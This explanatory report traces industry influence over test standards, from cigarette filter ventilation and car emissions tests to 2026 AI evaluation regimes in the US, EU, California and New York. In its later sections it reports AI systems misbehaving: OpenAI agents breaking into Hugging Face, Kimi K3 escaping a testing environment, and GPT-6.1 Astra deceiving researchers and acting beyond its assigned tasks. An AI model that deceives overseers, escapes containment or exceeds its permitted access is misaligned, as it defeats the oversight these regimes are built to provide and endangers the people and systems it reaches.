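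Ventilated cigarette filters may have made some cancers more common. According to *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, the US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design had increased lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, and implicated filter ventilation. The low test readings also did harm by reassuring smokers who might otherwise have quit.

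The National Cancer Institute drew on an archive of about 33 million pages of industry documents and found that cigarette companies had set out to lower their readings on the FTC's test. As early as 1961 the companies expected smokers to try to keep up their nicotine intake, and by 1975 their own tests had shown that light and regular cigarettes gave smokers the same amounts of tar and nicotine. The ventilated filter was legal and performed as the test required, but the marketing was fraudulent. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public about light cigarettes, among other things.

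### Who wrote the tobacco standard?

The tobacco industry had more influence over the international version of the test than over the first American one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has a committee on tobacco. In the 1990s, this committee relied on CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies, to develop and test methods for it to adopt.

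Apart from two people from its secretariat, only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body. The chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco and had invented a type of ventilated filter. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee advised colleagues to do the technical work within CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it.

Small changes to the test procedure could decide whether a cigarette was legal. A 1990 European law limited tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette. According to a 1993 Philip Morris memo, the Marlboro sold in Europe measured about 15.5. The company had organized a three-year effort to harmonize national test methods, and under the resulting ISO method the same cigarette measured about 14.5.

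In Baker's more innocent history, the FTC published the first standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its own. Different countries' methods later gave tar readings that varied by about 10%, and ISO adopted a common method in 1991 after laboratories had compared results. This is good evidence against the view that the industry invented the whole system. But it is compatible with the memo, because a company can want a common method for its own reasons even if that method is useful to everyone.

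Companies sometimes exposed each other's tricks. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay with a tar reading of 1 milligram, which rose to 5 when testers blocked the air channels in its filter. Philip Morris objected, and in 1989 the two companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's without changing the measurements for conventional ones. Philip Morris had a reason to challenge a design that gave its rival an advantage, but no reason to challenge one that it also used.

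### How long did governments take to respond?

Researchers found the problem by measuring smokers instead of cigarettes. By 1983, 17 years after the FTC adopted its policy, Neal Benowitz and colleagues had tested smokers' blood and found that low-yield brands did not give them less nicotine. In 1994 the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to hold a conference on the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, but public health agencies also asked for a delay so that scientists could first review the whole system.

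The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008. All four major US manufacturers opposed the decision, arguing that buyers needed a single method to compare brands. Philip Morris warned that companies might otherwise compete by choosing whichever test gave them the lowest figures. The FTC replied that the figures were "confusing at best" and that it would not let companies imply that the government endorsed the figures.

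The European Union still uses the ISO method, with limits of 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide per cigarette. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to enforce these limits with a more realistic test. According to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the campaign website TabakNee, cigarettes emit on average two to three times as much in real use as under the ISO method. Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) reports that a Dutch public health institute found smokers may take in more than 15 times as much. The two figures are consistent because the first is an average and the second is a maximum.

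The authority refused, and the foundation sued. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but did not bind the general public because the EU had never published it in its official journal. A Rotterdam court then decided that the method broke EU law because it took too little account of smokers covering the holes.

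In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not rely on a different method, because it had in fact had access to the ISO standards (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). On October 13 the final Dutch appeal court annulled the Rotterdam judgment, Blik op nieuws reports in *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

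In a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), the Dutch state secretary for health described the test as a method developed by the tobacco industry and acknowledged that another was much more realistic. The government was not defending the test on its merits, but a national government cannot replace a method written into EU law. Génération sans tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes that this power lies with the EU institutions, especially the European Commission.

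### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, carmakers measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions for European approval with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed, fairly gentle schedule of speeds. The rules left carmakers some freedom in how they prepared the car and set up the rollers.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared official fuel consumption figures with records from ordinary drivers, including those who logged their fuel on a German website. By the mid-2010s, new cars used 42% more fuel on the road than in the official test, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. That gap was more than four times as large as in 2001. The 2015 edition of the ICCT's *From Laboratory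 to Road* estimated that carmakers' use of leeway in the laboratory rules explained more than half of it.

A more realistic laboratory test replaced the old one in 2017. New Mobility News' *ICCT* (2024) reports that the gap fell from 33% to 8% with the change. But ICCT (2024) found that it had risen again to 14.1% by 2022 among cars registered in Germany. In Dutch fuel-card data, however, TNO (2025) found that the gap shrank until 2022 and has grown since.

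The gap between official and real CO2 emissions from new cars widened between 2018 and 2023. Official emissions fell by 28% but real emissions fell by only 15%, according to New Mobility News (2026). Real emissions from cars with combustion engines fell by 1%. Plug-in hybrids have the largest gap. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* found that they emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do.

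The carmakers' association replied that laboratory tests exist mainly to let customers compare cars, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Baker defends the smoking machine in much the same way. But the EU also uses both tests to enforce limits. The European Commission points out that official CO2 values determine whether carmakers meet their targets, so the targets work only if those values reflect real driving.

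### What did road tests change?

Europe went further with nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs. Diesel cars had to emit no more than 80 milligrams per kilometer in the laboratory, but many emitted several times as much on the road. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

The carmakers' association lobbied for a looser threshold on this test than the Commission proposed. In October 2015, representatives of national governments agreed to let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, or 168 milligrams. From 2020, the factor for new models would fall to 1.5, or 120 milligrams. Some allowance made sense because portable equipment is less accurate, but the factor of 1.5 was already meant to cover this. The rest of the initial allowance mainly gave carmakers more time. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying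 mattered, since several governments also wanted to protect their own car industries.

Even with these allowances, diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less nitrogen oxide in real driving than earlier models. CO2 still has no equivalent road limit, but new cars carry meters that record their fuel use, so regulators no longer have to depend on volunteers' records.

### Volkswagen's software

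Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls when it detected a test and weakened them in normal driving. This was different from designing a car for the laboratory test, and US law prohibited such software. The company sold cars with it in the United States from the 2009 model year, and eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

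The ICCT also helped to uncover this, partly by accident. It had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads, and expected them to be cleaner than European ones. In 2014 the researchers reported that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit. US regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after sales began. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Carmakers whose cars only used more fuel on the road than in the laboratory had not broken those laws, and the 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* stressed that its analysis was not meant to incriminate them.

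## What part did AI developers play in the US government's 2026 testing framework?

In June 2026 the US government began setting up tests for AI models. AI companies help write the rules for handing over their models, but government agencies write the tests in secret. The secrecy is meant to stop developers from tuning their models to the tests, as European carmakers could tune an engine to the old fuel test because they knew its exact schedule of speeds.

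OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading frontier developers, commented on a draft of the rules and reportedly got at least one thing they asked for. There are no reports that any company helped to write the test or set its threshold, but the government has published so little that this is only weak evidence that none did.

### What the order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

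The first was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides this after consulting other officials. The order does not list developers among those to consult, though agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

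The second task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Trusted partners, which may include companies that run critical infrastructure, get a model early so they can strengthen their defenses. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

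Companies therefore had an official role in the framework but none in the benchmark. The table applies this distinction to the five decisions that make up a metric.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reported input from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | The president, whose order covers cyber capabilities | Officials briefed three companies on early plans |
| Which measure stands for it | Government agencies, in secret | None |
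| How testers run the test | Agencies, partly through the framework they design with developers | Joint comments from three companies, with one request accepted |
| Where the threshold lies | The NSA director | None |
| Who reads the result | The NSA director and other officials | None |

### What happened before the order

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan. At that stage the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the whole oversight process, but the signed order does not create one.

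An earlier draft gave the government a much longer review window, according to The Next Web (2026). Trump called off the signing of a tougher version over fears that it would slow American AI development, after a dispute among the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides. The shorter window probably suited developers, but The Next Web describes a dispute within the administration and does not show that a company asked for the change. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quoted a leaked draft that already contained the clause against licensing.

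*OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026) describes a policy paper in which OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations under a civilian agency instead of the voluntary system led by the NSA. A company's public position may differ from what it says in private, but this is some evidence that the order did not simply give the largest developers what they wanted.

### What the companies changed

After the signing, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026).

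One of the AI developers' requests is public. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which relays reporting by Politico, the companies wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.

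The effect of this exception depends on its wording, which nobody has published. If it lets developers test a covered model on the public, some people could be using the model before the government finishes its review. If it applies only to small changes or to tests among staff, it may hardly affect the review.

The companies also commented together, which may matter because companies that negotiate as a group have less reason to point out when a rule is too generous to all of them. Philip Morris, by contrast, had a reason to challenge its rival's Barclay cigarette.

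### Who had seen the framework by August 4?

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by its deadline of August 1. The next day, officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. News reports disagree about what these companies had already seen:

- Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline.
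- Semafor reported shortly before the meeting that these three companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework.
- Politico reported that companies would review "a draft" at the meeting, according to Newsquawk's *The White House has a framework for how to review advanced AI*.

The first two reports could both be true if the three companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text. It is less clear whether the text was finished. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) also called it a "current draft" and reported that people at the meeting suggested a further event.

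The difference affects how much influence the wider group could have had. Meta and Microsoft could have asked for changes if the text was still a draft, but could only decide whether to take part if it was final. The outcome of the meeting is also unclear. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreements.

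On the day of the meeting, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

### What the framework reportedly covers

People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered model as a closed model (one the developer keeps on its own servers) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download.

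Under this definition, the benchmark and the framework are less separate than they appear in the order. The order bases coverage on a cyber capability threshold and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. If the reports are right, a highly capable open model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still go unreviewed. Developers commented on the document that seems to contain this exclusion, so they had a chance to influence which models the threshold applies to, though no report says they took it.

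There is no evidence that Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked for the exclusion of open models. Huang, who advocates open models, did meet Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the week before the August 4 meeting, and Nvidia staff took part in the meeting itself. A practical explanation for the exclusion is that a government cannot easily control a model that people have already downloaded. It is also unclear whether the exclusion helps the developers of open models. Nolan reports that some expect fewer regulatory obstacles, while others fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

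Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This means the government tests something very similar to what the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix problems and doesn't cover risks from models that a company uses internally. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Nolan, an unreleased model was involved.

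During the review, the companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and would limit their own employees' access. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

Late submission also makes it harder for developers to work out the secret threshold. A developer that could ask about many versions of a model might learn roughly which capabilities lead to coverage without seeing the test. It could then aim just below the threshold, as cigarette makers aimed for low tar readings. This remains possible because the order lets developers ask about models still in development, but a company that submits one nearly finished model learns much less.

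### The federal testing center

The government was already testing unreleased models when Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

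Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

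Developers could most plausibly have influenced the government's measures of cyber capability through the center. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says the cyber team works with experts in government, industry and evaluation organizations to improve its methods. The order also requires the agencies building the classified benchmark to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. Methods that developers helped improve could therefore have reached the benchmark, but nobody has reported that they did.

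In June the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) that results were still unpublished.

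At least one finding did become public. Khanna's letter quotes a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The evaluation found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The letter adds that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment the following month. Outsiders can compare a test result with later events only if someone publishes the result.

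The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. As of May, Congress had not established the center in law (Insurance Journal, 2026), which makes the center easier for an administration to reorganize.

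### Is the center still independent?

The center formally reports to NIST's director, but the White House seems to have become more involved. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

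In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, reported that the center still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or play down findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more influence and money.

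The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and at the end of September none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring. That probably makes it more dependent on the companies it tests.

### Should the framework be public?

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Campus Technology points out that a detailed test of offensive cyber skills could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test.

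Neither reason applies as strongly to the framework. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a lawsuit seeking the framework's text, argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that officials have already shown the framework to companies. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, and said only that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material. Some parts could still be sensitive, such as the security arrangements for unreleased models, which would be useful to thieves.

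Critics of the secrecy come from both left and right. In September, 28 organizations, including the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and strengthen those companies' market position.

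Smaller developers have a more immediate problem, because they cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. Forlini reports that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. The largest developers also have more staff to handle a classified review, although developers of less capable models may never need to submit a model for one. These advantages do not show that the large companies asked for secrecy.

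Five Democratic senators asked in August how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They proposed a public answer with a classified annex. That seems a sensible compromise, since the government could explain who makes each decision without revealing any test questions.

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director's role for a different reason. It argues that if the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. This concern would apply even if companies had no influence. The group proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centers.

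### How voluntary is the framework?

The administration presents voluntary cooperation as a way to protect national security without stifling innovation. Cooperation also gives officials access to unreleased models without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the reviews are too short. Because companies can refuse, they also have some bargaining power over the terms.

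The government has bargaining power too. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which forced the company to suspend worldwide access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security. Also in June, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of new models to partners the government had vetted.

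After that, a developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a review without consequences. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". So the companies may have felt pressure to accept it even if they helped write it.

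In September, after further reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing so.

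## Where does the law let AI developers set their own thresholds?

The European Union, California and New York mostly let AI developers set their own thresholds. Each company writes a safety framework describing which dangerous abilities it tests for, which results it would consider worrying and what it would do about them. Regulators then hold the company to that framework. In the US government's testing framework, by contrast, the NSA director sets a secret threshold.

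### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations.

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act names no protocols. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that this leaves developers to decide what the duty means in practice, while experts still disagree about how to evaluate models. They also see a reason for the vagueness, since detailed rules would soon be out of date.

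The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. It is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

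### What the developer decides

Under the Code, a developer divides each major risk into tiers. For example, the lowest tier for biological weapons might cover models that only repeat textbook facts, and a higher one might cover models that can guide a novice through laboratory work. The developer tests the model to find out which tier it has reached, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold it.

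| Decision | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Any further systemic risks, after considering a longer list |
| Which measure stands for it | Tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities | The measure, and whether to count the model's tendencies too |
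| How testers run the test | Methods must be state of the art and draw out the model's full ability | The tests, prompts and tools |
| Where the threshold lies | At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, and the developer must allow a safety margin | The tiers, the margin and the level of acceptable risk |
| Who reads the result | Outside evaluators must usually test the model too | Whether the risk is acceptable |

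This leaves room for very lenient thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would accept a model for release if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

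The developer's choice of benchmark can also determine how much testing a model gets. The Code waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. If the benchmarks miss a new ability, the model may not get the outside evaluation that could have found it.

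CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but points out that they must do so in advance. They therefore can't loosen their standards just because a particular model has failed. This is an advantage, similar to that of requiring a drug company to name its endpoint before a trial. A developer can still revise its framework later, but it must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

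### What the AI Office can challenge

The AI Office receives each company's full framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and give all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The office can ask for more samples.

The office can object that a tier is inappropriate, that a test is out of date or that the company's reasoning does not support its conclusion. But the Code does not require the office's approval before release, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's special protocol assessment.

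The timing makes it hard for the office to object before a model is released. A company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the office within five business days of finalizing it, which could leave the office about a week to read it. The report on the model isn't due until the day of release, and the office can let a company acting in good faith submit an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

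Since August 2, 2026, the office has had stronger powers to act afterwards. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, explains that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

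The Digital Omnibus, an EU law, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The political deal behind the amendment left the core duties of general-purpose model developers unchanged, according to the website Record of Record.

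The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. These requests are an early step, and it is not yet clear whether the office will reject a company's threshold.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to do so often. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that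 OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### How the Code was drafted

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, three of which wrote the safety and security chapter. The chairs of those three were Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts, but companies did not write them.

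Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Other participants mostly had to send written comments or attend large online meetings, where they voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

The Commission's explanation was that the Code mainly concerned model developers, and that other participants would receive minutes of the workshops. It makes sense to ask companies whether they can carry out a proposed test. But minutes arrive after the discussion, too late for other participants to question a company's claim that a test is impractical.

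The chairs said the result was a product of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that the work involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but that they considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Did developers weaken the drafts?

The provision that gives developers the most power asks them to define the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Lexis+, a legal information service, reported on an earlier draft that already included it, from when the Commission still hoped to finish by May 2025. So it was not a concession made in the final round of drafting, although companies could have argued for it in earlier rounds.

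The list of risks changed more. The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final Code requires every signatory to assess only four. It moved automated AI research into "loss of control" and dropped discrimination from the list. Developers still have to consider discrimination when they look for further risks, but they decide for themselves whether it counts as systemic.

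Developers wanted a shorter list, and in March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafts were making important risks optional. But there is also a legal explanation, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination isn't specific to them, since even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. The chairs could have made this change without pressure from companies, so it can't be confidently attributed to developers.

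The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) illustrates the same difficulty. In its introduction, the chairs say they focused on clarifying and simplifying the text, and they invite further feedback. A simpler rule may be easier to enforce or easier to satisfy, and readers cannot tell who asked for it by comparing drafts. A better record would list each company's request with the chairs' reason for accepting or rejecting it.

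### Who writes the European standards?

The Code may eventually matter less than technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company is presumed to comply with the law if it follows an officially recognized European standard, but not if it follows only the Code. JTC 21, a committee run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards. Its current work mainly concerns high-risk systems, not frontier models.

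In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9% represented civil society. The imbalance was less extreme than on the tobacco standards committee in the 1990s.

The count covers those who take part in drafting the standards, which national standards bodies then formally approve by vote. But drafting takes years of mostly unpaid meetings, and a large company can afford to send an engineer to all of them. Companies therefore probably have more influence over technical details than you would expect from their share of the members.

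### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use, but it lets them choose those thresholds. Catastrophic risks are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

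A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes misleading statements about doing so. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The company may change its framework, but must publish any important change within 30 days and give a reason.

This approach can punish companies for being careful, because a developer that promises a demanding test risks a penalty for skipping it that it could have avoided by promising less. But publishing the promises gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, employees and rivals can see how little a company has promised.

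Rules that a company writes for itself are also harder to enforce when their wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as having high cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An independent author might have written an equally ambiguous rule, but OpenAI was in the unusual position of explaining what its own rule had meant.

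New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks allowed. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

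Industry pressure is a more likely cause here than in the European case, because the opposition was public and the changes gave companies much of what they wanted. But Hochul also had a separate reason to copy California, since developers would then face similar rules in both states. The laws could still change, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

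### OpenAI drops its persuasion test

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The company would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category. It could release a model only if all four ratings were medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so a high persuasion rating no longer prevented a release. It said the framework should concentrate on severe new harms that happen suddenly or can't be undone, and that it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

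OpenAI's reason is plausible, since persuasion usually works gradually and a company may learn more by watching for real propaganda campaigns than by testing a model in a laboratory. But monitoring begins after release, so it can't replace a test that might have prevented the release. OpenAI also stood to benefit from having one fewer obstacle. Three months later, the final EU Code included harmful manipulation among its four required risks. As a signatory, OpenAI had to define tiers for a risk similar to the one it had just dropped, though it could choose where to set them.

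The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Still, under this clause a threshold can depend on what competitors do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a major release under its own standards. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra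 because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working on its own. This is good evidence that companies sometimes set standards they don't know they can pass.

It is weaker evidence about what a company will do when safety and profit clearly conflict. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or uses their apps without permission, so these faults also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A model that helped everyone very well, including someone building a weapon, would be a harder test of the company's standards. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and the AI Office had gained its new powers the month before.

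The faults also concerned the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The EU Code requires developers to define their tiers in terms of capabilities, but considering tendencies is optional. A company could therefore have no tier that deceptive behavior would trigger, although it would still have to judge the overall risk acceptable.

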